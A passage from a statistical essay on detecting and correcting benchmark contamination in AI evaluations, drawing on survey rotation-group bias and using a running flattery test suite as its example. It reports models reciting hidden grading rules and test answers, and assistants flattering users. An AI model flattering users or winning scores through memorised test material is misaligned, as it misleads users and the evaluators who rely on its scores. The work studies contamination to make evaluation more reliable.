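| Subtracts 1.2 points | 4.8% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 2.0 |
| Multiplies by 0.8 | 4.8% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
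| Multiplies by 0.8, then 0.7 | 4.8% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 1.4 |

The additive bias lowers both months' rates by 0.6 points, so it cancels out of the change between them. A constant multiplicative bias shrinks the change by the same proportion as the rate, here a tenth. If the bias also grows, the error is larger. We cannot tell these cases apart from one month's data, since all three rows start with the same figures. We need to see whether the gap between the groups changes when the overall rate does.

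The US bias has not been constant, either in percentage points or as a proportion of the unemployment rate. The gap between the first and eighth groups was 1.0 point in 2009–2013, when unemployment was around 9%, and 1.4 points in early 2014, when unemployment was 6.5%. A constant proportional bias would have made the gap smaller as unemployment fell.

Even an additive bias cancels only if each wave has the same mix of new and retained items. The flattery test doesn't meet this condition at the start, because all 800 scenarios are new in the first month but only 100 are new in the second. If exposure lowered the rate on every retained scenario by 2 points, the suite's rate would fall by 1.75 points between those months without any real improvement.

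The additive bias also does not cancel when we follow the same people. In the first row of the table, the newcomers in month 1 report 6.0% unemployment. If they are the veterans in month 2, they report 6.8%, so their unemployment seems to rise by 0.8 points instead of 2.0. Estimates based on retained scenarios have the same problem.

### Which group is right?

A gap between rotation groups proves that at least one group's figure is wrong, but not which one. The official US unemployment rate of 6.5% in early 2014 lay between the highest and lowest group figures, but there is no particular reason to expect an average of biased figures to be correct.

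Ahn and Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment*, argue that answers in the first interview are more accurate than later ones. Between July 2001 and December 2020, average unemployment was 6.7% in the first interview and 5.8% in the eighth. They think people find it embarrassing to keep saying they are unemployed, and become less engaged with each attempted interview. They estimate that the official unemployment rate is 2.0 percentage points too low on average, but this also includes corrections for people missing from the data and for job seekers whom the survey counts as outside the labour force.

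Experience can improve answers too. Bach and Eckman (2020), in *Rotation Group Bias in Reporting of Household Purchases*, found that people who had completed more waves of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey were more likely to say how much they had spent and less likely to round the figure. The number of purchases they reported did not fall. Bach and Eckman had expected answers to get worse with repetition. Burgard and colleagues suggest that experienced respondents may understand questions better and worry less about the consequences of an honest answer. Respondents may also learn that saying no avoids follow-up questions, which would make their answers worse.

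Sometimes repeated questioning changes the behaviour itself. Cornesse and colleagues describe a German employment panel in which unemployed people increasingly reported joining government labour-market programmes, and administrative records confirmed that they had joined. Their answers were accurate, but the panel members no longer represented unemployed people outside the panel.

Krueger and colleagues had no unbiased measure from outside the survey, which we would need to settle the matter. They compared the groups' unemployment rates with factory capacity use and the number of people receiving unemployment insurance. Earlier interviews tended to predict these somewhat better, but giving those interviews more weight did not improve predictions of inflation, wages or economic growth. The groups' rates also rose and fell almost together, so the dispute is mainly about the level of unemployment,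 and much less about when it rose or fell.

### How exposed test items differ from experienced households

Unlike a household in a survey panel, a frozen AI model doesn't remember earlier interviews unless the product around it stores memories between sessions. Running the same scenario a hundred times doesn't change the model. Exposure normally has its effect later, when the developer trains or adjusts another model.

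The number of waves in which an item has been used is a poor measure of its exposure. Suppose the developer finished training and adjusting April's assistant by the end of February. Scenarios first used in March cannot have influenced it, even though April is their second month of use, but scenarios used since the previous autumn might have. We would expect a gap between old and new items to appear when a new model arrives, not to widen a little each month as it might with households. An evaluator who knows the training dates should group items by whether they were first used before or after those dates.

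Contamination is also unlikely to shift every measured rate by the same number of points, because training on a flattery scenario can remove flattery only where the model would otherwise have flattered. If exposure removes a quarter of those replies, a true rate of 24% appears as 18% on exposed scenarios, and a true rate of 12% appears as 9%. A real improvement of 12 points then looks like 9, and the gap between exposed and new scenarios halves from 6 points to 3, even though exposure still removes the same share of flattery. These figures are derived from an assumed mechanism, not measured, and the share removed would probably vary between models.

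It is easier to decide which scores to trust here than in the survey dispute. Experienced survey respondents may avoid mistakes they made in their first interview, but a model's score on a scenario it has trained on has no similar advantage. The evaluator wants to know how the model behaves across the whole population of scenarios, nearly all of which it has never seen. If training has improved the model's behaviour generally, its scores on scenarios it hasn't trained on will also improve.

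Unexposed items can still give misleading results. A new scenario may have unnoticed flaws, such as ambiguous wording or a faulty pass criterion, and a new batch may happen to be easier or harder than the old one. An unexposed item is therefore a better standard than a first interview, provided it is sound and comes from the same population as the items it replaces.

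## How can fresh items be used to estimate contamination?

If an evaluator keeps a sealed reserve, exposure cannot have changed the score on the group of items that enters each month, but it may have changed the scores on older groups. Comparing these scores adapts a survey method that compares new respondents with veterans. Deng and colleagues' version of the method requires that each group be randomly selected and that all groups answer the same questionnaire. AI researchers have assigned exposure themselves in experiments where they controlled the training. The formulas below apply the comparison to a running evaluation, but they are derivations and have no track record in live AI testing.

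### Deciding the order of use by lottery

Suppose the flattery test's sealed reserve starts with 2,000 scenarios in 20 random groups of 100. Each group is then a random sample of the whole stock. Without any exposure, this month's assistant would have the same expected flattery rate, $\theta$, on every group. Let $F$ be its rate on the fresh group, $X$ its rate on the exposed groups, and $C$ the average change that earlier use has caused on the exposed scenarios. Then

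$$\mathbb{E}[F]=\theta,\qquad \mathbb{E}[X]=\theta+C$$

so $F$ is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour rate, and the exposed-minus-fresh gap, $X-F$, is an unbiased estimate of the contamination effect. Seven-eighths of the suite is exposed, so contamination shifts the suite's overall rate by $\tfrac{7}{8}C$.

Surveys need bounds or assumptions to account for people who drop out. Scenarios don't drop out, so evaluators can estimate the gap without either, unless they discard some scenarios after first use. Judge drift cancels out of the gap if the judges can't tell which scenarios are new, but it remains in $F$.

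The gap between exposed and fresh scenarios measures the effect of having been in the suite. This is smaller than the effect of being trained on, because only some exposed scenarios reach the training data. If a third of them do, and training on a scenario lowers its flattery rate by 18 points, the gap is −6 points, which is the figure an evaluator needs to correct a published rate. The gap also doesn't capture anything that affects fresh and exposed scenarios equally. If a developer trains on similar scenarios, both rates may fall by the same amount, and the gap will then be zero whether the model has improved generally or only on that kind of test.

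Two experiments have assigned exposure and measured its effect. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 four-option programming tasks whose right answers depended on a private list that the model could not work out from the task. Singh trained one copy of each model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so every task had both an exposed and an unexposed score. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. The exposure was heavy, at 64 training examples per answer. Singh also trained only one copy of each model per half, so the error margins leave out variation between training runs.

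*Hubble* (2025) compared pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data contained inserted test items. Accuracy rose on three tests after a single copy of an item. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed the published scores and estimated that the inserted items inflated accuracy by about 1 point for one copy and 40 points for 256 copies. Accuracy on held-out items from the same tests mostly did not improve, and on one test it fell.

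Such spillover can make the gap between old and fresh scores misleading. Zhang and Stadie trained one copy of a model on news-style documents that revealed the outcomes of forecasting questions, and another on the same documents with the outcomes removed. Since 83% of the outcomes were "no", the first copy also learned to lean towards "no" on questions it had not seen, which lowered its score on them. Partly because of this lean, a comparison of questions before and after the training cutoff gave a leakage estimate of 0.052 on their accuracy scale, roughly double the true average effect of 0.024 per exposed question. With similar spillover in the flattery test, the fresh score would still accurately describe the assistant's current behaviour on new scenarios, but the gap would overstate how much exposure had improved the score on old ones.

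### The exposure clock

The number of months an item has been in use is a poor guide to its exposure, so evaluators need an *exposure clock*, a record of what happened to the item before the tested model's training and tuning ended. For each group of items, evaluators note when it first went through a developer's interface and under what retention terms, when scores based on it became public, and when any of its text leaked.

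The clock gives a different reading for each model. Suppose the training and tuning of April's assistant ended in mid-February. The April suite contains eight groups, first used in September through April:

| Group first used | Before mid-February | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| September to January | Sent to the developer, scores published | Exposed |
| February | Possibly sent just before tuning ended | Left out of the comparison |
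| March and April | Nothing | Fresh |

Counting the March group as fresh doubles the fresh sample without adding any items. An assistant released in the same week but tuned until the end of March might have only one fresh group.

Mistakes about when items were exposed usually shrink the measured gap between exposed and fresh items. If exposure lowers the rate by 7 points but one of seven supposedly exposed groups never reached the developer in time to affect the model, the measured gap is −6 points. Counting an exposed group as fresh is worse, because it also biases the estimate of the behaviour rate. Companies publish only approximate training dates, so Zhang and Stadie repeat their analysis with the cutoff moved. An outside evaluator rarely knows when tuning stopped, and may have to count only the newest group as fresh.

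### What 100 fresh scenarios can show

In this cautious case, April's suite has 100 fresh scenarios and 700 exposed ones. With one yes-or-no result per scenario, suppose the assistant flatters in 20% of the fresh scenarios and 14% of the exposed ones. The gap is −6 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{100}+\frac{0.14\times0.86}{700}}=0.042$$

or 4.2 points. A gap this large in one direction or the other would occur about 15% of the time without any contamination. The 95% confidence interval runs from −14 to +2 points, so the data are compatible with exposure having removed most of the flattery and also with its having done nothing. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the fresh group. Even with an unlimited number of exposed scenarios, the standard error would be 4.0 points.

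Evaluators need enough fresh scenarios to make the standard error small relative to the effect they want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 so that four in five estimates clear that threshold. A 5-point effect therefore needs a standard error of 1.8 points. If the flattery rate is 20% on fresh scenarios and 15% on 700 exposed ones, the evaluators need about 1,170 fresh scenarios, or about 720 if they commit in advance to testing only for a reduction in flattery. With the 100 they have, they can reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more, which would mean that more than half the flattery had disappeared.

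A finding of no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that a suite is clean. Zhang and Stadie report the smallest detectable effect, also 2.8 standard errors, beside each null result, and do not treat a null result as proof that there is no smaller effect. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested a similar sample-size formula for detecting training items from a model's word probabilities. The formula gave small sample sizes, from 8 to 42 items in one set of trials, that were supposed to provide 80% power. The actual power was lower in all nine valid comparisons, between 1% and 74%. Simulating the planned test on earlier data gave much better sample sizes. The formula should be safer with hundreds of scenarios, but evaluators should also run simulations if the behaviour is so rare that the fresh group has only a handful of positive results.

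### More precision from the same scenarios

Running each scenario several times reduces the random variation from individual replies. Let $r$ be the correlation between two replies from the same model to the same scenario. With $k$ replies each, the variance falls to a fraction $r+(1-r)/k$ of its single-reply value. Wang's results on mathematics problems imply an $r$ of about 0.6, so four replies reduce the standard error from 4.2 to 3.5 points, and further replies cannot reduce it below 3.3.

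Counting the replies as separate scenarios would be a mistake. With 16 replies each, the suite has 12,800 results, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 3.3. This would make the evidence for the 6-point gap look much stronger than it is. Singh avoided this error by running each task 16 times per model and computing uncertainty across tasks. Shihab and colleagues likewise treat all the replies to an item as a single observation.

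Pooling months helps more, because each month brings new fresh scenarios. If twelve monthly gaps were independent, their average would have a standard error of $4.2/\sqrt{12}$, or 1.2 points. They are not quite independent, since most scenarios appear in several months, but here the repetition reduces the error. In the sum of the monthly gaps, a group has a weight of −1 in the month it is fresh and $\tfrac{1}{7}$ in each of the seven months it is exposed, so the effect of unusually provoking scenarios cancels out over the group's life. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive assistants, the standard error is closer to 1.0. However, the result is an average over all the assistants tested that year. If one of twelve releases had a contamination effect of −6 points and the others had none, the pooled estimate would be −0.5.

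A *reference model* can improve the estimate for a single release. It is a frozen model whose training ended before the items were exposed, rerun as a control. An openly available model that the evaluators run on their own machines is convenient, because the scenarios do not leave the building and no provider can update or retire the model. If $M$ is the tested model and $R$ the reference, the reference-model estimator is

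$$\hat C_R=(X_M-F_M)-(X_R-F_R)$$

Economists call this design difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used it to estimate how training on a passage changes a language model's ability to predict that passage.

With randomly assigned groups, the reference model's gap is zero on average, so any gap it shows is due to chance. For example, if it flatters less on the exposed groups, their scenarios probably provoke less flattery, which also explains part of the tested model's gap. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ across scenarios, subtracting the whole reference gap multiplies the variance by $2(1-\rho)$, which is no improvement at $\rho=0.5$. Subtracting only $\rho$ times the reference gap multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, which is an improvement unless $\rho$ is zero. Random assignment makes both versions unbiased,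 so the evaluators should choose the second.

| Design | Standard error of the gap (points) | Fresh scenarios needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One reply per scenario | 4.2 | 1,170 |
| Four replies | 3.5 | 590 |
| Unlimited replies | 3.3 | 460 |
| One reply, with a reference model (ρ = 0.5) | 3.6 | 660 |
| Sixteen replies from each model (ρ = 0.8) | 2.0 | 130 |
| Twelve months pooled, one reply | 1.2 | 45 a month |

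The standard errors assume 100 fresh and 700 exposed scenarios, and the last column also assumes 700 exposed scenarios. The correlations come from tests with correct answers, and tests of flattery could give different values. Still, adding replies and a reference model is likely to be much cheaper than writing another thousand scenarios.

### Age, batch and wave

Many evaluators don't have a large reserve. They write new items as they need them, so the fresh items are also the most recently written. Suppose a test has these results:

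| Scenarios written in | January test | February test | March test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 24% | 23% | 22% |
| February | | 24% | 23% |
| March | | | 24% |

Two explanations fit every cell exactly. The first is that each month of exposure lowers a scenario's flattery score by a point while the assistant stays the same. The second is that there is no contamination, the assistant improves by a point a month, and each new batch of scenarios elicits a point more flattery than the last.

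More data would not help. An item's age equals the date of the wave minus the date of its batch, so the three cannot vary independently. If the score changes by $\alpha$ per month of age, $\beta$ per month of writing date and $\gamma$ per month of testing date, then for any $k$

$$\alpha\,(t-b)+\beta\,b+\gamma\,t=(\alpha+k)(t-b)+(\beta+k)\,b+(\gamma-k)\,t$$

where $t$ is the wave and $b$ the batch. We can add any trend to the effect of age and hide it in the other two. Random assignment solves the problem by making $\beta$ zero: all the groups come from one stock, so the groups that enter later are no more provoking on average than those that entered earlier.

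Batch differences of this kind are common. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers and tested eight models on them. A contaminated model should do worse on questions from papers published after its training cutoff, but accuracy was 2.2 points higher on those questions, possibly because the newer papers led to easier ones. When the researchers turned abstracts from the same collection into fill-in-the-blank questions, accuracy was generally lower on the newer papers. The way questions are written can therefore change whether models appear contaminated.

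Differences in date can distort the estimate even when the questions are equally hard. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions that were all settled after the models' training ended, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, presumably because they knew more about events close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from before and after a cutoff are not enough to separate leaked answers from this legitimate advantage, however many questions there are. Separating them requires outside information, such as a clean reference model. The lottery provides that information for scenarios about flattery, but it can't be used for forecasting questions, because events determine when each one is settled.

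Items that spread across the web may differ from the rest, so sorting items by whether their text appears in the training data doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compared scores on apparently clean items with scores on the full tests. For Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it estimated that 52% of items were contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. Exposure may not have helped, or the exposed questions may have been harder, offsetting the benefit. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that its comparisons of this type are correlational and that a causal test would require retraining the model.

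We can avoid batch differences by comparing each item with a reworded version of itself, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) does. But this finds only contamination that rewording removes. In Singh's experiment, exposure raised accuracy by an average of 6.33 points on the original tasks and 6.28 points on paraphrases, so a comparison of the two would have missed almost the whole effect. That experiment is an extreme case, because the paraphrases kept the code that identified each answer. (Researchers have also written new copies of whole benchmarks, which raises the batch problem again.)

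Even a large reserve of items eventually runs out. Evaluators can prepare by holding back a few groups from the first stock and releasing them alongside the first groups of the second. The same model then responds to both sets before either has been exposed, so apart from chance, any difference between their scores comes from how the items were written.

### When fresh items are written later

Without such a bridge, evaluators have to use the reference model to remove the difference between batches. Suppose the new scenarios provoke more flattery, and the tested assistant flatters in 14% of the old ones and 20% of the new ones, a gap (old minus new) of −6 points. If a reference model that has seen neither set scores 18% and 22%, its gap of −4 points can only come from the scenarios and chance. The estimated contamination effect is −6 − (−4) = −2 points. The evaluators now have to subtract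 the whole reference gap, since subtracting only $\rho$ times the gap would leave part of the batch difference in the estimate.

Shihab and colleagues found that a raw gap can mislead. They trained a small model on 200 items from SQuAD, a reading test, and compared its word probabilities on those items with its word probabilities on 200 held-out items. When the training text contained only the answers, the raw gap was 0.19 standard deviations, which looked like a sign of exposure. But a twin model that had continued training without the items showed almost the same gap, and the difference between the two gaps was −0.01. When the training text contained exact copies of the items, that difference was 1.01.

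The estimator is correct only if, without exposure, the gap between old and new scenarios would be the same for both models. Economists call this *parallel trends*. It allows one model to flatter far more than the other, but it requires the change of scenarios to affect both equally, and "equally" depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the reference model flatters in 50% of the old scenarios and 56% of the new ones:

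| | Old scenarios | New scenarios | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested assistant | 14% | 20% | −6 | −0.43 |
| Reference model | 50% | 56% | −6 | −0.24 |
| Difference | | | 0 | −0.19 |

There is no sign of contamination when the gap is measured in percentage points, but there is when it is measured in log-odds, which are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a rate $p$. Based on the reference model's gap in log-odds, an unexposed assistant would be expected to flatter in 16.4% of the old scenarios. The observed rate is 14%, so the estimated contamination effect is −2.4 percentage points.

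We can't tell from these four rates which scale is right. Log-odds are plausible for low rates because a rate of 3% cannot fall by 6 points, but that is an argument from convenience. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that it is often unclear why parallel trends should hold on the researcher's chosen scale. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the assumption holds on every scale essentially only if treatment is as good as randomly assigned, the untreated outcomes don't change over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. Their result is about rescaling individual outcomes, which for yes-or-no outcomes only relabels the two answers and is harmless. Taking the log-odds of a group's average is a different operation and can change the conclusion, as the table shows. Randomly assigning scenarios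 removes this problem, because each model's expected unexposed rate is then the same on both sets, whatever the scale.

If random assignment is impossible, the best protection is a reference model with a similar rate on the fresh scenarios. When the two models' fresh rates are identical, the predicted unexposed rate on the old scenarios is the reference model's own rate there, whichever scale is used. With several reference models, an evaluator can also estimate how the fresh and old rates are related instead of assuming it. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, ran 20 models on an original test and a comparison test, fitted a curve relating the two scores, and used it to predict what another model should score on the original. In one illustration, a model that scored 60% on the comparison test was predicted to score 37% on the original but scored 72%, 35 points more. They checked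 the method by training models on half of a test's items and using the other half to measure the true effect. The estimates explained 94% of the variation in the true effects.

Finding a suitable reference model is difficult, because a model old enough not to have seen the items may be too weak to respond to the scenarios in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie audited a Qwen model with GPT-5 as the control, they found no significant leakage. Using the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead raised the estimate to 0.055, as they expected from a control too weak to show the same advantage on recent events. A newer reference model, however, may have seen the items too. As Dekoninck and colleagues note, the method then measures contamination only relative to the reference models, and so understates it.

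### Combining fresh and exposed scores

For the behaviour rate itself, the fresh score is unbiased but noisy, while the exposed score is precise but biased. A small amount of bias may be worth accepting. Let $w$ be the weight on the fresh score, and $V_F$ and $V_X$ the two variances. The mean squared error of $wF+(1-w)X$ is

$$w^2V_F+(1-w)^2(V_X+C^2)$$

and the weight that minimises it is

$$w=\frac{V_X+C^2}{V_F+V_X+C^2}$$

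In April's test, $V_F$ is 16.0 and $V_X$ is 1.7, both in squared percentage points. If the true contamination effect is −6 points, the best fresh weight is 37.7/53.7, or 0.70.

| Estimate of the flattery rate | Result | Typical error if $C=-6$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 700 exposed scenarios | 14% | 6.1 |
| All 800, equally weighted | 14.75% | 5.4 |
| 100 fresh scenarios | 20% | 4.0 |
| 70% fresh score, 30% exposed score | 18.2% | 3.35 |

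Weighting lowers the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 4.0 to 3.35 points. This gain is modest and depends on knowing the size of the contamination effect. The best weight for the fresh score would be 0.10 with no contamination and 0.90 with an effect of −12 points. A fixed weight of 0.70 beats using the fresh score alone if the effect is smaller than about 9 points in either direction.

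If the evaluators put April's estimated gap into the formula, the weight would be unreliable because that gap has a standard error of 4.2 points. Any rule based only on April's scores that is more accurate than the fresh score for some sizes of contamination must be less accurate for others.

It might seem better to correct the exposed score for contamination and then use all 800 scenarios. But if the correction comes from the same month's gap, then

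$$X-\hat C=X-(X-F)=F$$

The corrected exposed score equals the fresh score and has the same standard error of 4.0 points. Averaging the two just gives the fresh score, so the 700 exposed scenarios don't make the estimate more precise. Any gain in precision requires an assumption that links this month's scores to other months or other models.

One possible assumption is that contamination has the same effect every month. Suppose the previous twelve months gave an average gap of −6 points with a standard error of 1.2. The corrected exposed score is then 20%, with a standard error of 1.8 points, and combining it with the fresh score reduces the error to 1.6 (ignoring the overlap between months). If the effect varies between assistants with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined error is 2.6, still well below the 4.0 for the fresh score alone.

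But this assumption fails if April's assistant is the first one trained on the suite, because the earlier gaps will be near zero. The evaluators would then make almost no correction, give the exposed score most of the weight, and report a flattery rate of about 15% with a claimed error of 1.6 points, even though the rate on the fresh scenarios is 20%. Before borrowing from earlier months, they should at least check whether the new gap is consistent with the old ones, although this check has little statistical power with only 100 fresh scenarios.

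Developers could supply better information about contamination by choosing at random which items to expose. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some test items to the training data, use them to learn how memorised items look, and then correct for contamination in the rest. In simulations on MMLU with 30% of items contaminated, the uncorrected score was off by 13.1 points under heavy contamination, and the best correction reduced the error to 1.8. Under light contamination, the same correction slightly increased the error, from 1.8 points to 2.3. When the contaminated items were the hardest ones, giving less weight to suspected items still left an error of 22.3 points, because the remaining items were too easy. These simulations used exact copies of questions with correct answers, and the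 method needs the developer's cooperation.

An outside evaluator can instead use a reference model to check whether the fresh group is typical. If the reference model flatters more on the 100 fresh scenarios than on all 800, the fresh scenarios are probably more likely than average to provoke flattery, so the evaluator subtracts $\rho$ times the difference from the tested assistant's fresh score. This reduces the error from 4.0 points to 3.5 at $\rho=0.5$ and to 2.7 at $\rho=0.8$. The adjustment uses none of the tested assistant's exposed scores, so it works however much exposure has changed them.

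## What have newly written copies of old benchmarks revealed?

Most public benchmarks have no items held back from publication. *Excess Separability* (2026), on using a model's internal activity to detect contamination, advises test builders to set aside a random share of items at the start. It lists four well-known tests without such a set: MMLU, MATH, HellaSwag and ARC (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). Researchers who suspect that a test has leaked can still write a copy of it years later and compare models' scores on the two.

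A well-matched copy captures the combined effect of every kind of exposure to the original benchmark, including tuning against published scores, which leaves no trace in the training data. But nobody divided the old and new items at random, so a lower score on the copy may reflect unfamiliarity, greater difficulty or both, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes.

### A second ImageNet

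ImageNet tests whether a model can name the object in a photograph. Researchers had tuned models on the same images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Their candidate images came from the same photo site as the originals and were uploaded in a similar period. At least ten online workers judged whether each image matched its label. The share who said yes is the image's *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognise. The team then picked new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals in each category.

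When Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on a new copy of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if the cause were tuning to the old images, because they came after the longest run of tuning. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that was also copied, the figure was 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just harder, though they could not rule out tuning that had raised every model's score by the same amount.

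The choice of images also had a large effect on accuracy. On a new test set made up of the candidates with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. On another new set drawn from the same pool, it was 12 points lower. Both new sets had correct labels.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop to the matching itself. With about ten workers per image, an image's selection frequency depends partly on luck. The original builders had already picked out easily recognised images, while the new pool contained many poor ones, so a score of 75% was probably too high for a new image and too low for an original. The new images had seemed slightly easier in the first measurement, at 73% against 71%, but when the team measured again with 40 workers per image, the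 originals averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the drop unexplained, give or take 1.5.

The team behind the flattery test could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a reference model flatters in 24% of the old scenarios and 14% of a newly written pool. The team runs a short pilot and keeps new scenarios whose measured rates average 24%. If 70% of the variation in pilot rates reflects real differences between scenarios and the rest is luck, the chosen scenarios will average only 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 21% when the team runs them again. They would draw out 3 points less flattery than the old ones, which would hide a contamination effect of −3 points. The team can catch this by checking the match with a second run, because the first one influenced which scenarios it chose.

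### Arithmetic problems and popular misconceptions

For language models, the best-known copy is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The team had people write 1,205 new problems to mirror GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one of similar difficulty. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. The team then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

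Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, as we would expect if that text had leaked into their training data. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a gap did not mean that a model couldn't reason.

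Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that a strong model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them than that the company kept only its largest model's training data clean. If they are right, a model that has seen the whole test can still show no gap, because it could have solved most of the problems anyway.

The team checked the match in three ways:

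- Reviewers tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

These checks are reassuring but weak. People's results varied by about one problem each, so a test with fourteen people could not rule out that the new problems were a tenth harder. The two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, solve so few problems of this kind that testing them could hardly have revealed a difference. Zhang, Da and colleagues warn that the two sets, though highly similar, are not identically distributed.

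Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard and report that GSM1k does not meet it. They call a copy a *retro-holdout* if four tests fail to distinguish it from the original. Models older than the benchmark must score about the same on both sets, a trained classifier must be unable to tell the items apart, people must be unable to pick the new item out of three, and the items in each set must be about equally similar in meaning. Their copy of part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular false beliefs, passed all four. Twenty newer models scored up to 16 points lower on the copy than on the original. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5, so leading commercial models' scores seemed inflated on this benchmark, although they had not seemed inflated on arithmetic.

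A small set of items rarely produces a significant difference, so a copy can pass these tests without closely matching the original. On the difficulty test, the margin of error was 7 to 8 points for two of the three older models, so the copy could have been several points harder without failing. Measuring the difference to within 3 points, using a single model with accuracy near 50%, would require about 2,100 items in each set.

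Some items cannot be copied. TruthfulQA filtered one set of its questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues had to leave this set out.

### Changed tasks and recited answers

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two agents on 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and on altered versions of the same tasks from a set called MaxxBench. The alterations change either what the program must do or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without results from a model that has never seen the originals, we can't tell how much of each drop comes from lost familiarity and how much from the altered tasks being harder.

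The same researchers also found models reproducing test material that nobody had shown them. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden grading test checks. When solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model without later fine-tuning, recited 80% of GSM8K's test problems with their answers and 96% of the coding test HumanEval, in one case reproducing a typing error.

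Recitation is much stronger evidence of exposure than a drop in score, but it does not measure how much exposure raised the score. The researchers recalculated each score with every recited item marked wrong, which cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%. Its score without exposure was probably between the two, since it could presumably have solved many of the recited problems without having seen them. Testing the model on a newly written copy of GSM8K would give an estimate of that score, but would not show how the original problems had reached the model.

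Comparing scores on public and held-out items is unreliable when either set is small. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 held-out ones. Across 28 models, scores averaged 3.8 points lower on the public items than on the held-out ones, the opposite of what contamination would cause. The published interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points allows for chance in the choice of models but not in the choice of items. With only 30 public items, a few unusually hard ones could account for the whole difference. *AusClinBench* states that this comparison is not a test of contamination.

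A fresh test on the same subject is an even looser match. Liang, Yu and colleagues, in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate new private tests from recent research papers, in which a model must reorder sentences, fill gaps or choose what comes next. They compare the results with public benchmarks from the same field. If a model scores $p$ on a public test and $q$ on its private partner, that pair contributes

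$$\frac{2(p-q)}{p+q}$$

to its overestimation score. A clean model with 80% on an easy public test and 30% on a hard private one would get 0.91, although nothing had leaked. The private tests are in fact hard: the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got only about a quarter to a third of the answers right.

### Comparing items by date

If benchmark items are dated, evaluators can compare old and new ones without writing a new copy of the benchmark. LiveCodeBench collected programming-contest problems with their release dates and reported that models did worse on problems released after their training cutoff. Other researchers found similar drops on mathematics problems. Many people have taken these drops as a sign that the earlier problems leaked into the training data.

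The AI-written questions in *Test of Time* showed no such fall. Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 papers from a 26-month period and had the AI model o4-mini use them to write questions that took more than five steps to solve. People rejected 47 questions, and the remaining 1,643 were spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. The eight models tested came from four developers and had cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

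Scores rose by an average of 2.2 points after the cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.8. The average rise was 3.6 points in physics and 0.8 in mathematics. The interval is too narrow because it treats eight models in two subjects as 16 independent results. All eight models answered the same questions, so a batch of easy questions from later papers would have raised all their scores.

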